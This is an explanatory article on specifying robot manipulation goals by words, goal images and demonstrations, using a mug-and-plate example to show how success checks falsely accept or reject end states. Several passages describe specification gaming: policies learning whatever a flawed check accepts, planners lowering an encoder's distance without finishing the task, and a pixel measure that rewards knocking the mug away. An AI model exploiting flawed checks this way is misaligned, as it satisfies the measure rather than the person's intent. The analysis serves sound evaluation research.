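# How language, goal images and demonstrations specify a robot's target state

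## What does it mean to fix a robot's target state?

Robotic manipulation is the branch of robotics in which machines rearrange physical objects, for example by laying a table, emptying a dishwasher or shutting a drawer. Someone must first convey the goal, which is what the scene should be like at the end. The *specification* is whatever the robot receives to convey that goal. The *final state* is the arrangement and condition of the scene when the robot stops. A learned program, the *policy*, turns the specification and the robot's camera images into movements.

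In a *success check*, a person, a program or a trained model examines the robot's final state and decides, yes or no, whether it is acceptable. Researchers report the share of yes answers as a success rate, and they also use checks to train policies. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) trained a household policy across 150,000 instructions, such as putting an apple in the fridge, and rewarded it only when it completed a task or a part of one. A policy trained this way learns to produce whatever the check accepts, whether or not the person who gave the instruction would agree.

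A person can specify the target state in words, such as "put the mug to the right of the plate". A *goal image* is a picture of one finished scene. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or a robot carrying out the task successfully.

### The mug and the plate

Suppose a table holds a plate, a mug and a napkin, and a person wants the mug to the right of the plate. She would accept the mug if it stands upright with its centre 14 to 20 cm to the right of the plate's centre and at most 5 cm forward or back, a rectangle of 60 square centimetres. The handle may point anywhere and the napkin may lie anywhere. All the final states that meet this description form the *intended set*. A *relevant feature* is one whose value affects whether a final state is in the set. The mug's position relative to the plate and whether it is upright are relevant features, but the handle's angle is not.

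*Task Space Regions* (Berenson, Srinivasa and Kuffner, 2011) describes such sets by giving a lowest and a highest value for each of the six ways a rigid body can shift or turn, measured from a chosen frame. The paper uses these bounds for poses of a robot's hand, but they work just as well for poses of the mug.

| Quantity, measured from the plate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mug's centre, to the right | 14 cm | 20 cm |
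| Mug's centre, forward | −5 cm | 5 cm |
| Height of the mug's base above the table | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Tilt to the side | 0° | 0° |
| Tilt forward | 0° | 0° |
| Turn about the vertical axis (the handle) | −180° | 180° |

A real check for uprightness would allow a degree or two of tilt. It is not unusual to leave the handle's direction unspecified. The pick-and-place task in *Grasp selection analysis for two-step manipulation tasks* (2017) also asked for an upright object at a given position, within a small margin, and allowed any rotation about the vertical. The paper describes this variant as routine in households. However, the researchers' measure of a good grasp needed a complete goal pose, so they had to guess the angle that the task left free.

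### Acceptable states and the specification

The fullest formal account of all this comes from Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, a proposal for a standard task in which a robot must bring a physical environment into a specified state. A state *s* is the pose of every rigid part in the scene. If there are *n* parts, the set of all states is the product

*S* = *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₙ, with each *S*ᵢ = ℝ³ × SO(3),

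that is, three coordinates for where a part is and a rotation for how it has turned. The account covers rigid and jointed objects only and leaves out cloth and liquids, so the napkin had better be a stiff one. Velocities, masses and time are missing too. Batra and colleagues left them out on purpose, since they use the state to pose the problem and take no stand on the route to a solution. A goal such as "shake the bottle" therefore falls outside the account, because no arrangement of poses amounts to having shaken something.

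The scene begins in a state *s*₀, and the robot has to reach some state *s*\* in *S*\*, the set of acceptable goal states. One convenient way to define *S*\* is by predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the scene:

*S*\* = { *s* in *S* : *P*ᵢ(*s*) is true for every *i* }.

For the mug, one predicate tests that it stands upright on the table, another that its centre is 14 to 20 cm to the right of the plate's, and another that it is no more than 5 cm forward or back. No predicate involves the handle or the napkin, so both are left free. *S*\* is then exactly the intended set.

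The robot, however, never receives *S*\*. It receives a specification *g*, which a goal-specification function φ produces from the starting state and the acceptable set:

*g* = φ(*s*₀, *S*\*).

From then on the robot has only *g* and its own observations to work with, while the designer of a simulated experiment typically also has *S*\* and uses it for scoring. Batra and colleagues list five kinds of *g*: geometric coordinates, images, language, predicates, and experience, in which the robot explores the finished scene before the experimenter resets it. The list does not include demonstrations. The closest thing to one is a video that depicts the goal state, which need not show anyone producing it. They remark in passing that images and language can both leave the target state underspecified.

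A goal *g* specifies too little when φ sends two different intended sets to it. An intended set can have many members without causing this problem. The mug's has infinitely many, and the person would accept any of them. But a neighbour who wants his mug close against the plate, or with its handle towards his right hand, might use the same sentence, and a robot could not tell from the sentence alone which of the two people it was serving. Batra and colleagues write that several goal states may fulfil one language goal, which covers both the harmless case of one intended set with many members and the problem case of two intended sets with the same *g*.

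Their scoring method turns *S*\* into something a program can run by comparing each object's final pose with a target pose. The comparison may use only the distance between centres, add the angle between the two rotations, or measure how much the two volumes overlap. Each object passes or fails against its own threshold, and the score is the percentage that pass. They preferred this to averaging the distances because tolerances differ (a book may go anywhere on a table, but a flower has to go into a narrow vase) and because one badly misplaced object should not ruin the whole score. Predicates can also test how objects are placed relative to each other, such as the cup relative to the saucer and the saucer relative to the table.

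The robot must also pass a test that it has done no harm. If it fails, it scores zero, however well it placed its targets. In the simplest version, every object outside the task must stay where it was, within a threshold, but Batra and colleagues allow designers to relax this for individual objects, since some may not matter. Without that allowance, a robot that brushed the napkin aside and then set the mug down perfectly would score zero, even though the person at the table wouldn't mind.

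### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Every check has an *accepted set* *A*, the final states for which it returns yes. If *I* is the intended set, the check makes a *false acceptance* when the final state is in *A* but not in *I*, and a *false rejection* when the state is in *I* but not in *A*.

Roboticists often call a goal "underdetermined" or "overconstrained", and these faults in the goal lead to the same two errors in the check. When a goal is underdetermined, a check that tests only what the goal settles will skip some relevant feature or bound it too loosely, so it falsely accepts. When a goal is overconstrained, the check tests something the person does not care about, or tests a feature too tightly, so it falsely rejects. Fixing a goal takes more than finding the right setting on a single scale from loose to strict, as the mug example shows.

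The simplest of the thresholds above is the distance between centres. With the target in the middle of the person's rectangle, 17 cm to the right, the accepted positions form a disc whose radius the designer has to choose. The areas below are calculated from the geometry and assume an upright mug.

| Radius of the disc | Accepted area | Falsely accepted | Falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 28.3 cm² | 0 | 31.7 cm² |
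| 5 cm | 78.5 cm² | 22.4 cm² | 3.8 cm² |
| 5.83 cm | 106.8 cm² | 46.8 cm² | 0 |

A 5 cm radius produces both errors, and no other radius would eliminate both, because the acceptable positions don't form a disc. If the designer also required the mug to be within 15° of a reference rotation, the check would reject eleven of every twelve handle angles, all of which the person would have accepted.

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in the hand-written checks of three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They had a language-model agent read each instruction and the code of its check, propose states on which the two would disagree, build those states in the simulator and run the unaltered check. A separate model reviewed pictures of the states without seeing the code. The 568 proposals yielded 61 distinct defects,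 and two human annotators confirmed every one. Forty were phantom successes, in which the check passes an execution that does not fulfil the instruction, and 21 were silent failures, in which it rejects one that does.

The direction of a check's error depended almost entirely on the cause. Checks that left out a condition, accepted too large a region or returned a result before the scene had settled always produced phantom successes. Checks that added a requirement missing from the instruction always produced silent failures. Nearly all of RoboCasa365's defects produced phantom successes (17 to 1), while most of RoboDojo's produced silent failures (9 to 3). The common complaint that simulated success rates are inflated is therefore right about RoboCasa365, but RoboDojo's rates are too low.

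How much such defects matter depends on where a policy tends to stop. RoboTwin's check for pressing a bell accepted a gripper that had stopped above the bell without touching it. With a repaired check, one policy kept all its successes, another's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and a third, π0.5, lost every success. But across whole benchmarks, repairs changed at most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts and left the rankings unchanged. Similarly, the areas in the table above measure how many positions a check gets wrong, but a robot may seldom put a mug in most of them.

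Song and colleagues judged each check against the instruction as a person reads it, and their repairs removed every condition that the instruction did not mention. In one case, π0.5 placed a stapler on a mat at 5° off the angle that the original check required, and the repaired check counts this as a success. That result satisfies the instruction, but if whoever asked for the stapler wanted it square to the mat, the original check was right and the instruction was too loose. The 61 defects therefore show where checks differ from instructions, but the audit did not measure how well the instructions describe the intended sets.

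A strict threshold can produce false rejections even when everyone agrees on the goal. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) computed how far each attempt fell inside or outside a benchmark's success threshold. One task asks for two mugs on two plates, and the check requires the centre of each mug to be less than 30 mm horizontally from the centre of its plate. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy that extends a model of images and text to output robot movements), failed five attempts out of fifty. All five missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, with both mugs sitting on their plates. Judged by the instruction, the policy scored 100% rather than 90%, level with a rival that the benchmark had ranked above it.

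### Where a bad result comes from

When a check's result differs from a person's judgment, the specification may have been ambiguous, and whoever wrote the check may have chosen a reading the person did not have in mind. A mistake in the check can produce much the same disagreement. For example, one of RoboTwin's checks accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted but never shaken, although the instruction to shake it was clear.

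A check can also have the right criterion but get the state of the scene wrong. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They write that rule-based checks deserve trust only where both their criteria and their estimates of the state represent the task. One RoboTwin check treated the command sent to the gripper as a sign that the robot had let go, so it passed a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm in the air. Outside simulation, a check can't look up the true positions, so it usually relies on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested thirteen automatic detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5,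 and detectors came close to guessing when success depended on fine physical contact. A mug 14 cm from a plate is easier to judge than a peg in a hole, though a single photograph might not show whether the distance is 13 or 14 cm.

The robot may also fail at the movement. If the mug slips and comes to rest 25 cm out, the check correctly reports a failure, but in a success rate this looks the same as a false rejection. *Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of breakdown by cause that separates such cases. Its system generates a video of the task from an instruction and a photograph, tracks how the object moves in the video, and has a robot arm reproduce the motion. Of 60 real trials, 20 failed. Twelve failures arose in the generated video, half of them because an object changed shape or a new one appeared. Four came from the tracking and four from the arm.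 All four arm failures occurred in the task of covering a bowl with a scarf, which counted as done once the scarf hid a quarter of the bowl's top.

In simulation, giving a check the true positions and running it again shows directly whether its error came from perception or from the wrong criteria. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) relies on a similar comparison. Each simulated episode has two labels, one that a simple rule computes from the robot's sensing of its own body and one based on the object's actual pose. An episode is a false success if the rule's label is success but the pose shows failure. If the person at the table still disagrees with the result when the check uses the exact position of her mug, better cameras will not help, because the fault is in the criteria or in the specification behind them.

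## Which end states does an instruction in words leave open?

The instruction "Put the mug to the right of the plate" specifies which object to move, which object to put it beside, and on which side. Most people could follow it immediately, but it doesn't specify whether the result counts as a success if the mug is 24 cm from the plate, is lying on its side, or is to the right of the plate only when seen from across the table. A success check must return yes or no in each of these cases.

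### What the words leave unsettled

With two mugs on the table, "the mug" could be either until the speaker adds something like "the blue one". Video collections of people handling objects, which some roboticists use as training data, often lack such additions. In *TASTE-Rob*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their own collection of 100,856 videos with eight earlier ones and found that none of the eight included descriptions of the objects in its instructions. A description can also become outdated while the robot works. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose vision-language model to steer a robot arm. One of their tests on a moving conveyor belt is to pick up the object between two bowls. That description refers to the initial arrangement, and the bowls may have left the belt by the time the arm gets there.

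The destination can be just as unclear. One of Zhao and colleagues' instructions is to put "the white remote control to the Yellow Book". The remote is easy to identify, but it could belong on the book or beside it. Speakers also leave out the destination. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", which could mean putting them in a cupboard, a sink or a dishwasher.

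Words such as "near", "next to" and "in the middle" have no fixed range. A chair half a metre from a table may well be next to it, but a mug half a metre from a plate is not next to the plate. One task in Xu and Wu's study is to put a white mug in the centre of a table. No one expects the mug to be at the exact midpoint, and the speaker has probably never considered how many centimetres off would be acceptable.

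"Left" and "right" depend on the viewpoint. People can agree on what is in front of a stove wherever they stand, because the stove has its own front. A round plate has no front, so its right-hand side depends on whether it is viewed from the speaker's chair, the robot or a camera. If the robot faces the speaker across the table, the speaker's right is the robot's left.

The sentence about the mug also doesn't specify whether it should stand upright or where its handle should point. The person at the table left out "upright" because she took it for granted and left out the handle because she doesn't care where it points, but the words alone don't show this difference. A check that leaves every unmentioned feature free will wrongly accept a mug on its side, while one that holds every unmentioned feature to a default will wrongly reject harmless handle angles.

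A plural noun can leave open how many objects the robot should move. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of putting "the soda cans in the living room" in the kitchen's trash can. Presumably the speaker means all of them, including one behind the sofa, but not one that somebody is still drinking from. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" looks stricter, but it still leaves open whether a tomato counts as fruit.

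### What people leave out

Xu and Wu measured how much people omit in practice. Fifty college students aged 20 to 27, with no robotics experience, watched videos of a simulated robot carrying out 15 tasks, ranging from putting a banana in a bowl to tidying up toys. After each video, they worked out what the robot's user had wanted and wrote down how they would ask another person for the same thing, with no sample wording to copy. This produced 750 instructions.

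To score these, Xu and Wu divided each task into events, roughly one for each object the robot had to move, and each event into three components: the action, the object, and the destination or resulting state. Every component got a label σ. The label is 0 if the instruction omits the component, 1 if the instruction includes it but the listener has to work out from the scene what it refers to, and 2 if the words give it outright. For a task with *K* events there are 3*K* components, and two ratios follow:

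coverage η = (components with σ ≥ 1) / 3*K*

groundedness γ = (components with σ = 2) / 3*K*

A third ratio, δ = *J*/*K*, divides the number of separate manipulations in the instruction (*J*) by the number of events (*K*). An instruction that covers three placements with one phrase has a δ of 1/3. Two language models generated candidate labels, and the dataset includes only those that two human inspectors agreed on.

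| Events in the task | Average words | Components mentioned (η) | Components stated outright (γ) | Events listed separately (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Groundedness fell from 0.89 to 0.27, in good part because people described objects collectively instead of naming each one. "All the black objects" names no individual object, but in a given scene it can specify the final state as exactly as a list would. The share of components that people actually omitted, 1 − η, rose from 0.05 to 0.26. The students were more likely to shorten their instructions when a common rule covered the events, such as all black items going in the bin. Only 12% of their instructions then listed the events one by one, compared with 63% when no rule covered them.

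Coverage is also limited, because it counts missing components but doesn't measure how loosely the others are specified. "Put the mug to the right of the plate" has an action, an object and a destination, so its coverage is a perfect 1, but it leaves distance, viewpoint and orientation open. The distinction between stating something outright and leaving it to the scene is also hard to draw. Xu and Wu give "in the left bin" as an example of a direct reference and "in the bin on the left" as one that depends on the scene, although both depend on whose left is meant.

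Xu and Wu also had the students write to people, because speakers who believe they are addressing a robot may become unnaturally literal. The figures are therefore good evidence about ordinary requests. A robot's owner might leave out less, especially if the robot has already misunderstood her a few times.

### What the gaps cost a robot

Xu and Wu then tested three policies on the 120 tasks of RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, using various wordings that a language model generated. Each policy attempted each task ten times in each wording. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the instruction still dealt with every event separately.

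| What the instruction contains | π0.5 | π0-FAST | Cosmos3-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination | 38.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| The same, with references that depend on the scene | 35.2% | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| The desired outcome instead of the action | 33.5% | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| The action, with references missing | 26.9% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| The intent only | 22.8% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
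| The intent only, with references missing | 18.8% | 8.8% | 16.0% |

The wordings rank in the same order for all three policies. Results change little when the policy has to find "the bowl on the left" or infer that a banana that should be in a bowl needs picking up, but considerably more when the instruction omits the object and the destination or gives only a purpose.

The last row is surprising because π0.5 kept about half of its best success rate with an instruction that, by Xu and Wu's count, contains none of the components. The policy could probably infer the task from the scene. 64 of the 120 tasks involve only one event, and a robot facing a banana and a bowl has few sensible options. Success with a vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that the policy understood it.

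Failure is harder to interpret because each RoboLab task has one fixed success predicate, which Xu and Wu applied to every wording of the task. For example, "I want to clear the table" is one wording of the task of putting a banana in a bowl. A robot that moved the banana to the kitchen counter would satisfy the speaker but count as a failure. Putting it in a bowl on the same table would count as a success, though the table would be hardly any clearer.

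An inspector compared the generated instructions with the demonstrated tasks and found that 96.0% fitted, or 90.6% for tasks with a general purpose such as tidying. The inspector checked whether each sentence suited the scored final state, but not which other final states would have suited it equally well. The 15.2-point drop from the full wording to the intent alone therefore combines real failures with attempts that may have satisfied a reasonable reading RoboLab does not score. Xu and Wu's success rates do not separate the two, but people could do so by judging the final states against the sentence the robot received.

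Failures on collective wordings are firmer evidence of a weakness in the policies, because ambiguity can rarely explain them. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" allows much the same final states as a list of the yellow objects. On tasks with more than one event, π0.5 succeeded in 23.5% of attempts with the full list, 15.9% when the instruction grouped several objects under one verb, and 13.1% with a collective phrase, though the sets of tasks differ slightly.

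A robot can fail to carry out even a complete instruction because of how the instruction is presented. On the same multi-event tasks, π0-FAST's success rate rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when it received the complete commands one at a time instead of all together. The commands specified the same amount in both cases, so success rates are a poor measure of how much an instruction leaves open.

### How a check fills the gaps

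Either a model or the designer of a check has to settle whatever the speaker left open. The simulated benchmarks in these studies use predicates to do this. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the household benchmark that Choe and colleagues used, each goal is a set of logical predicates on the states of objects, and a robot earns partial credit based on the share of them that are true at the end.

A predicate for a word of degree, such as "near", needs a numerical threshold. The check that Mensah and Kress-Gazit examined defined "on the plate" as less than 30 mm between centres. With a fixed threshold, the check gives the same result every time, and anyone who reads the code can dispute the number. But the speaker usually never sees it, and it is the same for every speaker, including the neighbour who wants his mug close against the plate.

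Outside simulation, a written criterion can replace the predicate. Choe and colleagues' system uses a language model to split the instruction into subtasks and write a completion criterion for each one. A vision-language model then compares the criterion with camera images. The criteria describe states ("the can is in the trash") rather than actions ("the robot placed the can"), because verifying an action would take a sequence of images instead of one. A written criterion can still leave gaps, as the original instruction did. For example, neither makes clear whether a can balanced on the rim of the bin counts as in the trash.

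A carefully written success criterion can still rule out end states that an instruction leaves open. In Li and colleagues' system, the planning model attaches a success criterion to every subgoal. For carrying an object, the criterion requires the robot to reach the destination and keep hold of the object on the way. For tests of whether a model can recognise a finished subgoal, they also wrote a rule that holding an object at its target is insufficient if the subgoal requires release. Such a rule, correctly applied, would have caught the RoboTwin error in which the check passed a computer mouse that the gripper still held above its stand.

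In the prompt for those tests, left and right mean the viewer's left and right in the image from the fixed external camera, unless the subgoal states otherwise. The view from the moving camera on the gripper must not change these meanings. "In front of the stove" keeps its usual meaning. In a companion test, where the model has to choose the robot's next movement, the directions of movement follow a frame fixed to the robot's base. The prompt therefore includes a warning that a target on the right of the image may not require a movement to the right.

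The designers chose this convention. It is a sensible one, and the test could hardly have had an answer key without some convention. But if a product used the same rule, a user sitting opposite the camera who asked for the mug to be put on the right would get it on her left, and the check would count that as correct.

Even when the meaning of an instruction is settled, a model can be wrong about whether the goal has been met. Li and colleagues tested six models on 80 yes-or-no questions about whether subgoals were finished, with the criterion and the viewpoint both spelled out. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 82.5%, and two of the six models got no more than half right. Choe and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind. A robot had to grasp a trash can, and at a preset moment their system sent the views from all three cameras to the vision-language model. The trash can was in plain view of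 the head camera, and the model classified the subtask as complete although the gripper had not closed. Their remedy was to ask only after the gripper had closed on something, and to send the view from the wrist camera.

### What a trained judge accepts

A designer can also give the instruction to a model trained to recognise success instead of writing a criterion. How close counts as "near" then depends largely on the labels in the model's training data.

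Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models to watch a video of an attempt and score it from 1 to 5 for progress on the instruction. Large public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the researchers had to manufacture failures. They kept a successful video and swapped its instruction for one the robot had not fulfilled, sometimes a near miss. They also cut successful videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. Together these methods yielded 54,135 examples, and people verified the ones in the test set. (A score from 1 to 5 becomes a success check only once somebody decides whether a 4 will do.)

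Suppose one of the original videos shows a robot setting a mug down beside a plate. It provides a success for its own instruction, a failure for "put the mug on the plate", and a partial score if it is cut short with the mug in mid-air. There is no example of the robot following the right instruction and setting the mug down neatly, but 5 cm too far away. Such training should make a model good at identifying which object and destination an instruction refers to, but the examples show the limits of "beside" mostly through where demonstrators happened to put things. Lee and colleagues did add attempts from RoboArena, an evaluation of robot policies, and some of those presumably ended with an object slightly out of place.

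In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on 52,598 recorded attempts, including real failures, to judge whether a robot completed its instruction. The model receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the final view from any other cameras. It outputs a probability of success, and the tests use 0.5 as the threshold for counting an attempt as successful. Chen defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt. Dropping an object, placing it incorrectly, leaving the attempt unfinished or doing the wrong task counts as failure. The definition doesn't specify what makes a placement incorrect, so here too that has to come from the labels.

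For 10,216 of the attempts, which hobbyists and others had shared publicly, the labels came from other models. Chen kept an attempt only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both put the probability of success at 0.9 or more, or both put it at 0.1 or less, and if Claude Opus 5.5, where it had given a label, was on the same side. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also removes the borderline attempts, from which a judge could learn how close counts as "near". RoboJev therefore learns to accept what the other models confidently accept, and Chen acknowledges that agreement among them may not remove errors they share.

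The same difficulty affects the test. One person watched 200 of these public clips, each from a different dataset, and could not judge 65 of them either way. Chen left those out of the accuracy figure, and RoboJev matched the person's verdict on 126 of the other 135, or 93.3%. Some of the 65 were probably unclear because the camera missed the crucial moment, the cause Chen stresses, but others may have been unclear because the instruction itself was unclear. The 93.3% is a fair figure for clear cases, but a working check also has to return something for the remaining third.

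Chen also did not test whether rephrasing the instruction changes RoboJev's verdict. Sensitivity to phrasing is a known weakness of similar models, and a judge with this weakness accepts different sets of end states for two sentences that mean the same thing.

### Exact words and their price

It would be wrong to conclude that language is too vague to fix a target. In Li and colleagues' system the vision-language model issues commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm", and the format for a movement requires one direction and one distance in a known frame. Very little is open there. A person can be just as exact about a final state:

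"Stand the mug upright with its centre 14 to 20 cm to the right of the plate's centre, as seen from my chair, and at most 5 cm nearer to me or farther away. The handle and the napkin do not matter."

Taken literally, this instruction allows exactly the intended end states. It takes 42 words, while "Put the mug to the right of the plate" takes nine, about the average that Xu and Wu's students used for a task with one event. Hardly anyone would say the longer version at dinner, and most people could not state their own tolerances in centimetres. Some would rather draw the scene. The trials of RT-Sketch, a policy guided by hand-drawn goals, compared sketches with ambiguous sentences. Words can specify a target state precisely, so the common complaint that they specify too little is fair only as a description of how people usually talk.

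An exact instruction can still be ambiguous, and it can rule out end states the speaker would have accepted. "2 cm to the right of the plate" does not specify where the 2 cm begin and end. If the plate is 20 cm across and the mug 8 cm, a 2 cm gap between the rims puts the centres 16 cm apart, but a 2 cm distance between the centres would put the mug on the plate. A check that held the mug to within half a centimetre of the 16 cm position would also reject nearly everywhere else the speaker would have been happy to find it. Instructions without numbers can be too narrow as well. If a speaker wants the table clear, RoboLab's "put the banana in the bowl" rules out the counter, the fridge and every other place she would have accepted.

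### The check for "next to the plate"

Suppose the person settles for "put the mug next to the plate", and a designer writes a check that accepts any upright mug with its centre 14 to 25 cm from the plate's centre. With the sizes above, the rims touch at 14 cm. The upper limit is the designer's guess at where "next to" ends. The accepted positions form a ring around the plate with an area of

π(25² − 14²) = 429π ≈ 1,348 cm².

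Her 60 cm² rectangle lies entirely inside the ring, so the check accepts every position she intended. But the ring covers 1,348 cm², so if a robot put the mug down at random inside it, only about 4.5% of attempts would satisfy her, and the check would pass them all. The table compares this check with others a designer might write, again assuming that the mug stands upright.

| Instruction and check | Accepted area | Intended share of the accepted area | Intended area rejected |
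|---|---|---|---|
| "Next to": 14 to 25 cm, any direction | 1,348 cm² | 4.5% | 0 |
| "Next to": 14 to 20.6 cm, any direction | 719 cm² | 8.3% | 0 |
| "To the right of": right half of the first ring | 674 cm² | 8.9% | 0 |
| "To the right of": within 45° of straight right | 337 cm² | 17.8% | 0 |
| "2 cm to the right of": rims 2 cm apart, within 0.5 cm each way | 1 cm² | 100% | 59 cm² |
| The 42-word instruction, from her chair | 60 cm² | 100% | 0 |
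| The same without "as seen from my chair", from a camera opposite her | 60 cm² | 0% | 60 cm² |

The far corners of her rectangle are 20.6 cm from the plate's centre, so the second row is the tightest ring that includes every position she wants. Even with this ideal distance limit, the intended share rises only to 8.3%, because most of the unwanted positions are in the wrong direction. Changing "next to" to "to the right of" raises the share slightly more, without any tuning of the distance.

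The instruction in the last row has nearly the most exact wording in the table, but its check is by far the worst. The check uses the view from a camera opposite her, so the rectangle it accepts is on her left and does not overlap the one she wants. It therefore gets every position in either rectangle wrong. Five more words in the instruction, or a question from the robot, would have prevented this.

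## What does a goal image require, and what does it leave out?

The person can put the mug where she wants it and photograph the table instead of describing it. She then doesn't have to choose between "next to" and "to the right of", and if she uses the robot's own camera, it is clear whose right she means. But the photograph shows only one of the arrangements she would accept, and it fixes every visible detail. The mug's centre is 17 cm to the right of the plate's, its handle points at the window, the napkin is slightly askew, and the lamp casts a shadow across the cloth. If the robot's arm was in view, the photograph also shows its pose.

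A photograph cannot accept or reject anything by itself. No later picture will match it exactly, because camera noise alone changes some pixels. A designer who wants a success check therefore has to add a measure of how much two pictures differ, and a threshold for how much difference to tolerate. If *o*(*s*) is the camera's picture of the final state *s*, *g* the goal image, *d* the measure and ε the threshold, the accepted set is

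*A* = { *s* in *S* : *d*(*o*(*s*), *g*) ≤ ε }.

Two checks that use the same photograph can accept very different states, so whether images specify too much, as people often say they do, depends largely on *d*.

### Comparing every pixel

The most direct measure adds up the squared differences in brightness, pixel by pixel:

*d*(*o*, *g*) = Σₚ (*o*ₚ − *g*ₚ)².

In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) had a robot plan its pushes by predicting what its camera would see. They ruled out scoring plans by the total pixel difference between the predicted image and the goal image, because the arm and the shadows take up so much of the picture that they dominate the total. A planner using this score would often move the arm to its position in the goal image and ignore the smaller objects.

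A calculation shows why. Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel picture, taken from above, covers a table 85 cm across. The mug, simplified to a square, fills 6 by 6 pixels. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the mug and the cloth differ in brightness by 0.5. Somebody standing near the lamp darkens a quarter of the picture by 0.15.

| Scene, compared with the goal image | Pixels that differ | Sum of squared differences |
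|---|---|---|
| Mug 4 cm out of place | 36 | 9.0 |
| Mug missing | 36 | 9.0 |
| Mug 8 cm out of place | 72 | 18.0 |
| Mug 30 cm out of place | 72 | 18.0 |
| Mug exactly in place, extra shadow | 1,024 | 23.0 |

The only scene the person would be happy with has the worst score. Any threshold loose enough to accept it would also accept a mug anywhere on the bare cloth, or no mug at all. Removing a badly placed mug halves the difference, because the picture then has one wrong patch instead of two, so a robot minimising this measure would do better to knock the mug off the table than to leave it standing. The score also stops changing once the mug no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, so from 30 cm away a small push in the right direction doesn't improve it.

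### Following chosen points

Ebert and colleagues let the user mark the pixels that count. She clicks on a point on the mug and then on the place where that point should end up. For each plan, the robot's model predicts where the point will go, and the cost of the plan is

*c* = Σₜ E[ ‖*d̂*ₜ − *d*_g‖₂ ],

where *d̂*ₜ is the predicted position of the point after *t* steps, *d*_g is its destination, and E is an average over the positions that the model considers possible. A mug 30 cm away now costs more than one 8 cm away, and the shadow no longer counts. Neither does anything else the user hasn't marked. A mug lying on its side gets a perfect score if the marked point is in the right place, although marking a second point would settle some of its rotation.

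The robot also has to find the marked point again in every new picture. Ebert and colleagues trained a network to align each new picture with both the first picture and a goal image in which the user had marked the same point. Their method gave more weight to whichever alignment matched the colours better, and this weighting can go wrong when two objects have the same colour. On long pushes the robot succeeded in 66% of attempts with this method, 45% with a standard tracking program and 20% when it relied on its own predictions. On short pushes all three methods reached 83%. The goal image is particularly useful near the end of a push, when the object is close to its position in that image.

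To score these attempts, a person marked where the objects had stopped, and an attempt succeeded if the object was less than 15 pixels, or about 7.5 cm, from the goal. A circle of that radius around the mug's photographed position covers 177 cm², including the whole 60 cm² rectangle that the person at the table would accept. A mug whose centre is only 9.5 cm from the plate's would also pass, even though it would be resting partly on the plate, since the rims touch at 14 cm.

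### Distance in a learned representation

Clicking on points takes some effort, and many researchers have hoped that a neural network could pick out the important content by itself. An *encoder* φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training on large collections of images teaches it to give similar embeddings to pictures with similar contents. The measure is then the distance between the two embeddings:

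*d*(*o*, *g*) = ‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖₂.

This measure should be less sensitive to changes in lighting and more sensitive to changes in objects. But an ordinary encoder's training includes no information about which object the user has in mind.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an encoder, VIP, so that the distance would reflect progress towards the goal. Their training data were videos of people doing everyday tasks. They treated the last frame of each clip as its goal, charged a cost of 1 for every step before it, and discounted later steps by a factor γ slightly below 1. If a frame is *k* steps from the goal, its ideal distance is therefore

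‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖₂ = 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

A robot can use this distance without any further training of the encoder. Its reward for each movement is the amount by which the distance to the goal image shrinks:

*R* = ‖φ(*o*ₜ) − φ(*g*)‖₂ − ‖φ(*o*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*g*)‖₂.

In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera angles, a planner using this reward succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% when it could try more plans. Ma and colleagues ran the same test with encoders that other researchers had trained for other purposes. With those encoders, trying more plans often made the results worse. A planner that tries more plans is better at finding ones that score well, and here it found plans that reduced the encoder's measure of distance to the goal image without completing the task. A success check that applied a threshold to the same distance might accept the resulting states.

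On a real robot, Ma and colleagues used VIP's reward to weight the steps in about 20 demonstrations per task, so that the policy learned mostly from the steps that made progress. The robot then folded a towel in nine attempts out of ten, compared with two out of ten when every step counted equally. It never succeeded with the reward from R3M, an earlier encoder trained on the same collection of videos.

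VIP measures the number of steps to the goal image, but the person at the table only needs the mug to reach one of the states she would accept. Turning the handle to match the photograph takes extra steps, so VIP can treat the task as unfinished when she would already be satisfied. Shadows are less of a problem because people in videos rarely try to move them, which gives the encoder some reason to ignore them during training.

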